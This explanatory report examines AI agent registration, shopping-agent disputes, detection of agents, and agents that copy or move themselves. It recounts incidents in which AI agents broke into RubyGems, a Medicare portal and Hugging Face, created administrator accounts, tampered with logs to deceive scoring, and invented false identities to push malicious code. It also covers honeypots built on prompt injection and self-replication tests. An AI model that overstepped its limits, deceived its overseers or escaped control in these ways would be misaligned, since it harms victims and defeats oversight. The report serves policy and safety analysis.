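Whoever runs a checkpoint may refuse agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Amazon has been accused of this in its dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and refusing to stop when asked.

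In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon's site. An appeals court paused the order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges found that Amazon was unlikely to win under federal or Californian hacking law because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's warning that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September, the court refused to rehear the case.

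The ruling left Amazon free to rely on its contract with its customers, and ten days later it did. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking terms they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon had asked Meta to remove its shop from Muse and that Meta had declined. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, this time relying on contract law, and that case continues. On 1 December 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that the judge had cut parts of the complaint but allowed the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

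Amazon has some reasonable complaints. Its terms require agents to identify themselves in the requests they send, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, and Muse didn't. Amazon also says Muse appears to capture and store customers' passwords. Meta says the passwords are in secure storage and Muse can't see them. Both statements could be true, since software can store a password and use it without showing it to the model. But customers still have to trust Meta's storage, and if it failed, Amazon would probably have to deal with their complaints.

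Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep other companies' agents out. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at more than $68 billion. That revenue depends on people looking at Amazon's pages. Perplexity made the same point, saying that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. Amazon also runs its own shopping agents, including Buy for Me, which buys from other brands' websites. Buy for Me is more open than Muse because it identifies itself and lets brands opt out, but it still leaves each brand to object.

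Registration would not have settled either dispute. Amazon knew who ran both agents, and either company could presumably have passed a registry's checks. Amazon wanted to be able to refuse them, and a reliable identifier would have made that easier by letting it block every Muse request with a single rule. An operator that expects a site to block it has a good reason not to identify itself. A registration rule that gives agents no right of entry could therefore lead some honest operators to disguise their agents.

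### Small and open-source developers

Meta has the leverage to negotiate access for Muse. It is a large customer of Amazon's cloud business, and The Paypers reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, agreed to let Muse complete purchases. A volunteer who writes a free shopping agent has nothing comparable to offer. If five delivery networks each kept their own list of trusted agents, and each application took 20 hours, the volunteer would need 100 hours before the agent could work reliably across the web, time a large company could easily spare.

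Open-source agents are also harder to register because their developers don't run them. If 10,000 people download the volunteer's agent, each may have to register as an operator. The volunteer could register on everyone's behalf, but would then have to answer for whatever they did with the software. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can sign every request with one key. The rule would therefore favour agents hosted by large companies over those that people run for themselves, even if registration were free.

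Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI, which publishes open models, supported Perplexity in court by joining the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) from EFF, a digital-rights group. After the ruling, EFF called it the right conclusion because users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. On that view, a website should have no more say over a customer's agent than over their choice of browser. The comparison fits an agent that fills a basket while its user watches better than one that runs overnight and can place a large order while its user is asleep.

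The usual reply is that shops should be free to choose whom they serve. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which generally operate with restaurants' agreement. This freedom may do little harm where customers have alternatives. For example, someone who wants to use Muse can buy from a Shopify merchant. A dominant marketplace is harder to avoid, and so is a content delivery network, because its decision to block an agent can apply at many shops.

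Lawmakers could separate the decision to register an agent from the decision to admit it. A public registry, or several competing registrars under the same published rules, would decide who qualifies, and every delivery network would have to accept the same credential. The volunteer would apply once instead of five times. Senator Warner's draft goes further by giving registered agents access to large platforms on equal terms. This would prevent the most obvious abuse, but it would also force a platform to admit agents it may sincerely believe are unsafe, so the platform would need a quick way to suspend one.

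A penalty for wrongful refusal would help too. In the earlier example, the shop turned away any visitor who seemed more than 10% likely to be an unregistered agent. If it also expected to pay an average of $5 for every person or registered agent it wrongly refused, that threshold would rise to 28%. The shop would still turn away some honest customers, and the volunteer's users would still have to register. Limiting the duty to payments and other risky actions would spare most of those users, since a free agent that only compares printer prices could keep working without a credential.

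## How can an unregistered agent be noticed and traced?

An unregistered agent has no credential for a shop to check. It sends the same kinds of requests as a person with a browser or an ordinary program, such as one that compares prices. The shop needs other evidence to recognise it as an agent, and if the agent does harm, somebody must find out who runs it. A registry helps with both tasks only when operators comply. Otherwise, organisations depend on inventories of their own software, visitors' behaviour, decoys and reports from victims.

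### Finding agents on an organisation's own network

Inside an organisation, security staff can compare what is running with what they have approved. A hospital, for example, would list its agents, the accounts each one uses and the systems it may reach, then look for anything that doesn't match. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for this work.

An account that no one can explain is a good sign of an unregistered agent. In early July 2026, OpenAI's security staff were investigating the failure of Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to agents in its tests, when they found a user account that agents had created for themselves. OpenAI describes this discovery in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, along with the removal two weeks later of 22 administrator accounts that its models had made.

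An inventory shows which agents should be present, but not what they are doing. OpenAI had started all of these agents itself, so a complete inventory would have listed them all. Many of its tests also shared one Artifactory credential, which makes it harder to tell from the logs which test took a given action. OpenAI removed the credential from new tests after the failure.

### Telling agents from people by their behaviour

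A public website can't list its visitors in advance, but it can collect a browser fingerprint, which consists of details such as the browser's version, the screen size and the installed fonts. It can also record how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with human users on a website built to record browser fingerprints and behaviour. The agents and the people booked flights, shopped and took part in a forum. Fingerprints were of limited use because several agents had the same one, but behaviour distinguished the agents from people and from one another. Wang's method detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

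*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested three ordinary machine-learning classifiers that sort visitors into humans and bots, and all three missed many AI agents. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, misclassified 30.0% of the agents as human. Two neural networks misclassified 34.5% and 39.1%.

These results are compatible. Wang's figure shows how many of seven known products the method could recognise in a controlled test designed to find them. The classifiers had only two categories, human and bot, and AI agents don't clearly belong to either. Both studies suggest that websites need detectors made for agents, but neither shows how well such a detector would work on products it hadn't encountered before.

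The second study also found that the useful signal came from how browser-control software produces clicks and keystrokes, not from the model's cycles of reasoning. All the agents it tested used one such tool, Playwright, so the finding may not apply to agents built differently. Programmers also use Playwright to test websites, so a detector relying on this signal could mistake a harmless test for an agent.

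Some researchers try to identify which agent product is visiting a site. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines the timing of an agent's traffic, how it sets up encrypted connections, the form of its web requests and its behaviour in the browser. A shop could use this to treat two companies' agents differently. It wouldn't learn who was operating an agent, since thousands of people may use the same product. It also couldn't tell whether the agent was registered, because registered and unregistered copies would presumably behave alike.

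### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a website's 1,000,000 sessions come from unregistered agents, and its detector catches 95% of those sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

The detector flags 950 agents and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 999,000 sessions, which is 9,990. Of the 10,940 total alarms, only about 9% (950 ÷ 10,940) are right. At five minutes per alarm, an employee would need more than 900 hours to check them all.

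The detector may catch fewer than 95% of agents. If it caught 70%, as the random forest did, and wrongly flagged 1% of other sessions, only 6.5% of its alarms would be right. Catching every agent would raise that share to only just over 9%. To make half the alarms right while catching 95% of agents, the site would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to slightly under 0.1%.

The share of sessions that come from unregistered agents matters just as much. If they accounted for 100,000 of the million sessions, the original detector would raise 95,000 correct alarms and 9,000 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be correct. If a registration rule worked well and more operators registered, unregistered agents would become rarer and a larger share of the alarms would be false.

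A second test could help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 900 agents and 100 other visitors would fail both, and 90% of those alarms would be right. But the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. Someone who uses a keyboard instead of a mouse because of a disability might fail both tests on every visit.

Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the site does after an alarm. It could slow down 10,940 sessions for a few seconds without doing much harm, but blocking them all would turn away more than ten legitimate visitors for each unregistered agent.

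### Asking people to prove that they are people

So many false alarms give a site a reason to ask every visitor for proof instead of studying mouse movements. A registered agent would show its credential, a person would show proof of being human, and the site would refuse any visitor with neither.

Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues described such a proof in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person and hasn't already received a credential. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. Each website sees a different pseudonym but can tell if the same person tries to open a second account there. The design relied on AI at the time being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

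Proof of personhood has since advanced unevenly. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, issues a credential after scanning a person's irises. World predates the paper, and Spain's data-protection authority had already ordered it to stop collecting iris data in March 2024. EU law instead requires member states to offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. People will be able to use the wallets to prove selected facts about themselves, but the law keeps their use voluntary.

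The main objection is that the burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong. In the example, the site would ask for proof in as many as 999,000 legitimate sessions because of 1,000 unregistered agents. Some visitors have no identity documents, and others have good reasons not to give an issuer their documents or an eye scan. Pseudonyms stop websites from tracking a person, but they don't protect someone whom the issuer refuses. If most of the web required a personhood credential, an issuer could shut someone out of much of public life by withholding one.

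A personhood credential also doesn't show who is at the keyboard, since the woman who wants a printer could prove she is human and then leave her agent to shop. Limiting each person to one credential is more useful against a fraudster who wants 10,000 accounts. Proof of personhood therefore seems reasonable for opening accounts, voting in online polls and claiming free trials, but excessive for reading a page or buying a printer.

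### Decoy systems

Decoys largely avoid the base-rate problem. A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks worth attacking but has no genuine users, so hardly anyone has an honest reason to log in. It is hard to tell which intruders are AI agents.

*LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024), by Reworr and Volkov, describes an early attempt to detect AI agents. They modified Cowrie, a widely used decoy server, and placed messages addressed to language models in its files and elsewhere. If an intruder followed the instructions in these messages, the decoy could prompt it to reveal its original instructions. They also timed its answers. They considered an intruder that answered sensibly and very quickly to be probably an AI agent, because they assumed that an ordinary bot couldn't handle human-like questions and that a person couldn't respond as fast as a language model.

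The method depends on prompt injection, which attackers also use against honest agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection. Training that protects the shopping agent could therefore make this kind of decoy less effective. Some attacking agents can also recognise decoys. According to the same study, one agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 19% of cases by default, and in 97% when its instructions described what to look for.

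Newer decoys respond to what the intruder does. AgentSnare adds false files and services during an attack, and AgentTrap gives a series of false answers that build on one another. Another system, BlackSea, leaves files that run code on the attacker's machine. That could produce much stronger evidence of who is responsible, but the defender would be breaking into a computer that might belong to someone other than the attacker. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents worked partly through a machine rented by an uninvolved customer of the cloud company Modal, so a counter-attack could have hit that customer.

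Decoys catch only agents that look for systems to break into, so they would miss an unregistered agent that makes a large purchase by mistake.

### The RubyGems attack

Many investigations start with a victim, who may know what happened but not who did it. On 11 May 2026, somebody began flooding RubyGems, a public repository for code in the Ruby language, with malicious packages. According to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*, new accounts appeared every two to three minutes, and RubyGems closed registration for four days.

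RubyGems noticed the attack quickly, but its purpose was unclear. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described it that week as an attack on the repository's engineers and staff, but many of the packages collected public information from British local government websites. The agents also tried to steal users' credentials. Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* reported that it was unclear whether they had succeeded.

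Four months later, on 11 September, researchers at the non-profit Nightingale Collective publicly linked the activity to OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* sets out their evidence. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in the name or listed it as the author. The agents had also retrieved 49 of the same files as agents that had taken over a German-language wiki, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web-reading service that the wiki agents had used heavily.

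The "oai" label was weak evidence, since anyone could have typed it to blame OpenAI. The overlap with the wiki was stronger evidence because OpenAI had already confirmed the agents there were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also found the similar files and methods the most convincing part of the case. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were responsible and said they had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks".

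The researchers said that OpenAI had never told RubyGems about the attack. Willison suggested that OpenAI either still couldn't find the attack in its own logs or had found it and chosen not to say so. Either would be a serious failure, but not one caused by a lack of registration.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

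OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the agency responsible for Medicare found it almost 36 hours later. Agency staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

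Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and promised to examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Without OpenAI's email, the government might never have known there was an agent to trace.

### The Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, with software that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from over 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Safety filters on commercial models had blocked this work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines.

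Hugging Face knew what the agents had done but not which model they were using, and even the model's name might not have been enough to identify the operator.

The decisive evidence came from comparing OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records. Agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network, which at first seemed unrelated. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. Seven days after the intrusion ended, the companies could conclude that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI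 announced this on 21 July, according to its report.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. By 26 May, an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff traced suspicious activity to a test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator control of the Artifactory server. They took it offline and made repairs, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) concluded that the company had failed to act on several warnings.

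Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also examined the evidence, working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had run in separate test environments, and that some had tried to tamper with logs to deceive the test's scoring system. Such tampering could also mislead an investigator, so organisations need to keep logs where their agents can't change them.

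### The agent with false identities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, with internet access on and the developers' cyber-misuse filters off. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 of them.

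In the worst case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project on GitHub. It looked up the project's maintainers and created several false identities to press one of them to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

The unauthorised activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. It ended after AISI's general network monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within about an hour. Real-time monitoring designed for the exercise might have caught the agent sooner, but AISI had none.

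The maintainer found part of the problem by judging the code, and AISI's security staff found part by judging the traffic. Neither had to decide first whether they were dealing with an AI. For dangerous actions, judging the activity itself may often be more reliable than trying to distinguish agents from people. But AISI warns that in several cases people's vigilance narrowly prevented harm, and a more capable agent might get past them.

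### Which failures would registration have changed?

All of these agents belonged to organisations that could easily have registered them. OpenAI and AISI had identifiable offices, staff and legal responsibilities. Registration would mainly have given a victim the operator's name, if the agents had used their credentials. It wouldn't have repaired a vulnerable server or made anyone respond to a warning.

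Signatures might not have identified OpenAI's agents, which reached the internet by a route the company hadn't intended and so would probably have bypassed any system that added a signature to approved traffic. If each agent had held its own credential, some of those on RubyGems might have shown it, since they made little effort to hide and even labelled packages "oai". The agent that invented people on GitHub would have had good reason to withhold its credential.

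| Incident | What registration might have changed | What it would have left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | A check on each new account might have blocked the agents or identified OpenAI | OpenAI's failure to tell RubyGems |
| Medicare portal, June | Signed requests would have left OpenAI's name in the portal's records | The vulnerability, the government's failure to notice and OpenAI's delay in reporting |
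| Hugging Face, July | A public record of who owned the Artifactory server might have saved a few days | The use of real users' credentials and OpenAI's missed warnings |
| AISI exercise, July | A personhood or operator check on each GitHub account might have stopped the false identities | The open internet access and the lack of live monitoring |

A duty to refuse unregistered agents would also have had mixed results. RubyGems and GitHub could demand a credential when somebody opens an account. The Medicare portal offered public statistics without a password, so its operators had little reason to ask who was reading them. At Hugging Face, the agents used credentials that real users had accidentally exposed. The company would have had to question software that appeared to be working for its own customers, many of whom legitimately automate their uploads.

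The long delay in the Medicare case calls for a different rule, requiring operators to report incidents promptly. A registry could support that rule by recording whom to contact, but it would need to list potential victims as well as operators. OpenAI seems to have lacked a contact at the Australian agency who would read its message at once.

These incidents probably make tracing look easier than it would be for the agents a bar is meant to exclude. In every case, the organisation running the agents had records of their actions and eventually admitted responsibility. Someone who ran a downloaded model to commit fraud would not willingly keep such records or admit responsibility. Investigators would have to start from whatever the agent had used, such as a rented machine, a payment card or somebody else's account, and hope that the company providing it had checked its customer's identity.

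## What happens to registration when an agent copies itself or moves?

A registry entry describes an agent at the time of registration, but software is easy to copy and move. The operator or the agent itself may start more instances, the agent may move to another provider or country, or somebody else may run the same model weights. An entry that names the operator usually stays accurate as long as the operator controls the agent, but one that describes a single instance or machine can be out of date within minutes.

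### Does the entry still describe what is running?

Suppose a firm registers its printer-buying agent and then goes from one instance to 500. An entry for the firm or the configuration would still cover them all, but the firm would need 499 more entries if the law required one for each instance. A single entry couldn't show which instance had ordered forty printers by mistake, so the firm would still need good logs.

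Agents can also start other instances without asking the user to approve each one. Arbel and colleagues point to Kimi K2.5, whose developer says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. If the sub-agents run on the operator's account, the registry entry still leads to the right person, but it may not describe them correctly, since the agent might give them new instructions or pick a cheaper model for them. If the agent opens an account with another company and starts a sub-agent there, nothing connects that sub-agent to the entry unless somebody adds a link. The child entries that Blycha and colleagues propose for copies would provide this link, but only if the software running the agent creates them automatically or the agent cooperates.

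An agent may do this kind of copying to carry out its assigned work rather than to escape. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a test in which agents have to spread a changing workload across computers, and starting another copy is one way to do that. In a second test, an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service to save resources, so an agent might start copies to keep the service running. The operator of such an agent could end up with more instances than it expected, even if no one told the agent to copy itself and the agent broke no instruction about copying.

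Moving an agent need not cause much trouble if its registry entry doesn't depend on a location. Cloud companies constantly shift work between machines. Arbel and colleagues note that a single conversation with a language model may use chips in data centres on different continents, so there may be no one country where the agent is running. It makes more sense to record where a court can reach the operator, and to require an update when the operator changes cloud provider. If a firm moves its agent from a provider in Ireland to one in Singapore, the entry still names the right firm. But if the agent has moved itself, the operator may no longer be able to switch it off. In that case, a victim could use the entry to find someone who might pay compensation but couldn't stop the harm.

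A registry entry is least accurate when someone other than the registrant runs the weights. A copier can take the weights alone, the weights and the standing instructions, or the whole agent, including its memory of past conversations. Someone who downloads an open model and writes their own instructions has made a new agent, which they would have to register separately. Neither the model's developer nor anyone who has already registered an agent built on that model would control what the new one does. If an intruder copies a whole agent from a firm's server, the copy may be almost identical to the registered agent, but the firm on record doesn't run it. Whether the copy can pass as registered depends on what happened to the agent's keys.

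### What a copy takes with it

A private key in an ordinary file travels with the rest of the agent's files, so a shop can't tell the copy's signature from the original's. Revoking the key stops the copy at every shop that checks for revoked keys, but it also stops the original until the operator enrols a new key.

Giving each instance its own credential limits this damage. Arbel and colleagues compare it to the workplace chat service Slack. If a thief steals an employee's laptop, the IT department cancels that employee's access and everybody else carries on working. A firm with 500 agents could likewise cancel one agent's credential. This helps only if the stolen instance held a narrow credential, because a thief who took the firm's master key could issue credentials to any number of copies.

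A key inside a security chip stays behind when an agent copies itself to another machine, so the copy couldn't sign anything by itself. But if an intruder still had access to the original machine, the copy could send messages back for the chip to sign. Hardware keys protect best against copies that have lost contact with the original machine.

They also make legitimate moves harder. A firm that changes cloud provider must enrol a new chip before its agent can sign from the new machine, and a strict rule would shut the agent out until the registry updated its entry. Virtual chips avoid the delay, but the cloud company could presumably copy one along with everything else on the machine.

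Short-lived credentials offer another protection, because a copy that takes one can use it only until it expires. The copy must then ask the registrar for another, and the registrar can refuse. But if the copy also took whatever the registrar requires for renewal, such as a software key, it can renew as easily as the original. A short life is therefore useful mainly when renewal depends on something the copy doesn't have, such as a hardware key or the operator's own login.

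### A 24-hour and a 90-day credential compared

Suppose a registrar issues an agent a credential at 9 a.m. on a Monday. A copy of the agent escapes with the credential but without the means to renew it. The operator notices and revokes the credential at 3 p.m. Most shops learn of this from the registrar's list of revoked credentials, but one shop's download has failed, so it keeps using its old list. The copy orders a £150 printer there every hour.

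| | 24-hour credential | 90-day credential |
|---|---|---|
| Life left at revocation | 18 hours | 89 days and 18 hours |
| Orders the shop could accept | 18 | 2,154 |
| Value of those orders | £2,700 | £323,100 |
| Renewals a year for a million agents | 365 million | About 4 million |

The 90-day figure is a worst case, in which only the credential's expiry limits the damage. The shop would surely notice the printers or repair its list before then. If that took three days, the copy could place 72 orders worth £10,800 with the longer credential and still only 18 with the shorter one.

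That protection makes honest agents more dependent on the registrar. If agents renewed only when their credentials expired and the registrar went offline for a full day, every agent with a 24-hour credential would be locked out by the end of the outage. With 90-day credentials and evenly spread renewals, only about one agent in 90 would be. Agents that renewed their 24-hour credentials after 12 hours could keep working through an outage of up to half a day. Drake's proposed five-minute tokens would limit the copy to at most one order, but a registrar outage would stop every honest agent within minutes.

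These measures only help if someone notices the copy. If the original and the copy share a software key, both can keep renewing the registration. The registrar might see a warning sign, such as two requests a day from an agent that should send one. But a firm that runs 500 instances under one key would also send extra requests, so the warning works best when every instance has its own key.

### What tests of self-replication have measured

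These weaknesses matter more if agents can copy themselves without help. The most detailed measurements of this ability come from *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025. It divides replication into four stages: obtaining the model weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy on it and keeping that copy running. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require.

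According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy and keep access to the machine. The institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

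The tasks were easier than they would be in the real world because UK AISI ran them in a closed environment and, where it could, replaced payment firms and cloud providers with simulations. This matters for registration because a simulated provider can test whether an agent follows the sign-up procedure, but it has no fraud team watching for odd customers. The tests also took each component separately, so passing them doesn't prove that a model can replicate, though failing them is good evidence that it can't.

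If an agent had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. If it could try ten times without anybody noticing, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chances differ from stage to stage, so these aren't estimates for any actual model. They do suggest that noticing failed attempts may be as important as making each attempt harder.

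Pan, Dai and colleagues made a much stronger claim in 2024, that existing AI systems could already replicate themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites their 2025 follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. The dispute is largely about whether making a working copy where computing power is already available counts as replication, or whether the copy must also be able to survive among suspicious providers.

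*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) compared Pan's work with RepliBench and gave them the same quality ratings. Both measured something relevant to replication but covered only part of it, and their results might not carry over to real conditions. Pan's results counted as evidence for the capability and RepliBench's as evidence against it, so the review rated the overall evidence "speculative", its label for a question that the evidence doesn't settle. Neither study showed an agent replicating for a sustained period while it also had to acquire resources and avoid detection.

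That verdict is probably somewhat dated. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, and they warn that the models they covered were a generation behind. Their review counted *RepliBench* as evidence against the capability, but scores on its tasks had been rising fast.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) goes further than the component tests, reporting a chain of copies across machines in different places. The most capable systems may not be able to do the same because, according to the paper, a rogue frontier system would need to steal or recreate its own weights and might need specialised equipment to run them. The paper also predicts that each generation of models will bring self-replication closer to cheap hardware, where it would be much harder to contain.

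UK AISI, whose report covered models released up to October 2025, had found no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The 2026 paper says that frontier agents have attempted it in controlled evaluations. Both can be true, since researchers often design evaluations to provoke the behaviour. In a 2024 experiment that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, a model tried to copy out its weights more often under conditions meant to trigger such attempts. The motive matters less to a registry than to safety research, because an agent that copies itself to finish a job faster can leave the records just as wrong as one that is trying to escape.

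### Is a copy harmless without money and computing power?

Arbel and colleagues give a reason not to worry too much about unregistered copies. If an agent secretly stores its weights at a hidden web address, the file can't do anything there. They compare it to DNA in a test tube. To become an agent again, it needs a computer to run on, and to achieve much, it needs money. Under their scheme, the copy would have no company of its own through which to hold assets, like a person without a bank account, and sellers of computing power might prefer registered customers.

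Their argument also covers copying inside a registered company. Any money a new copy spends on computing power is no longer available to the original, so an agent that cares about its task would make copies only when they were worth the cost. That could well restrain an agent with a fixed budget, but it would do little to restrain one whose operator pays for whatever computing power it uses.

The argument is right about the file in the folder but weaker on how hard it would be for a copy to get resources. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considered how agents outside human control might earn money, including through cybercrime, and use it to acquire more computing power. It found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale. The paper analysed what could happen rather than testing it, and it assumed agents more capable than those of the time. Still, the RepliBench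 results tend to count against Arbel and colleagues, since the models did best at obtaining money and computing power.

An agent that made money from crime would still have to buy computing power from someone. Stopping every fraud is hard, but there are far fewer sellers of large amounts of computing power than possible victims, and customer checks by cloud providers could make big purchases difficult. A growing agent population would also leave more traces. The resource argument seems much stronger for an agent that needs to rent thousands of chips than for one that needs a single machine.

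An agent that breaks into a computer can use its processing power, electricity and internet connection at the owner's expense, without needing a bank account or a willing seller. The break-in may also help hide the agent, because anyone who traces its requests reaches the owner first. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents worked partly through a machine that an uninvolved customer had rented, so they did not need a cloud company to accept them as customers.

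Open-weight models, which anyone can download, present a simpler problem. A person who already owns a suitable computer can run an agent without using a provider or stealing a model. If the machine draws 500 watts and electricity costs 25p per kilowatt-hour, running the agent for 24 hours costs £3.

UK AISI explains that developers can't solve this problem after releasing a model's weights, because they no longer host the model and so can't patch its weaknesses. Users can disable any separate monitoring and cheaply remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The same would presumably apply to registration. Arbel and colleagues say that some developers wouldn't train models to identify themselves voluntarily, and that some users would undo the training. They cite a version of OpenAI's downloadable model from which members of the public had removed most of the safeguards.

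The models that people can run privately are only slightly weaker than the best commercial ones. Citing outside data, UK AISI put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. A bar on unregistered agents that relied on companies keeping their strongest models on their own servers might therefore lose some of its effect within a year of each new model's release. The largest open models need far more memory than a home computer has, which slows this down, but a business with a few servers of its own could run them without using a cloud provider.

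A lack of resources limits how many unregistered copies can run and how capable they can be, but even a copy with very few resources can do some kinds of harm. The agents that probed the routers in Arbel and colleagues' household example, for instance, were small and cheap. How large a population could grow depends on whether copies spread faster than people remove them.

### Moving to a country without the rule

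Suppose Germany barred unregistered agents and Brazil didn't. An operator could move an agent to a Brazilian server in an afternoon. If the German law required only operators in Germany to register, an operator who also moved to Brazil would escape it. If it also required German shops to refuse unregistered agents, moving wouldn't help the agent buy a printer from one of them, because the shop would ask for a credential wherever the request came from.

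The agent could still buy from Brazilian shops, and it could still harm people in Germany without going through a checkpoint, for example by looking for badly protected routers or posting fraudulent advertisements on a foreign site. German investigators might learn who was responsible but be unable to do much about it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people behind agents will be outside the jurisdiction, too poor to pay damages, or protected by politics. Identifying these people through a register is much less useful.

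Strict checkpoints would also shut out honest foreigners. If Brazil had no registry, a Brazilian who wanted a German printer would have no acceptable credential for her agent. Germany could let foreign operators enrol in its own registry, but if thirty countries did the same, an agent that shopped in all of them would need thirty registrations.

Mutual recognition would reduce that burden. Each country would accept credentials from the others' registries if they met minimum standards, much as countries already recognise one another's companies. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent's company that registers in Delaware and deals with firms in Singapore, Germany and Brazil in one day. They suggest two models: the Basel Accords, which set common standards for banks, and the Hague conventions on private international law. Such agreements take years, but Arbel and colleagues expect that if large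 economies acted alone at first, others would have a strong incentive to follow.

That seems plausible for businesses. A firm that wants its agent to buy and sell in Europe or the United States would probably press its own government to join. A country that earns money by hosting operators nobody else wants has much less incentive to join.

An entry would also have to mean the same thing in every registry. Estonia's bill would give a code to one agent per person, Senator Warner's draft would register the company that provides an agent, and Drake's system can identify an agent without naming a human. A German shop that accepted all three could confirm that each agent was on some register, but it couldn't always find an accountable operator. A limit of one agent per person would also have little effect if someone could register one in each of thirty countries without the registries comparing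 names.

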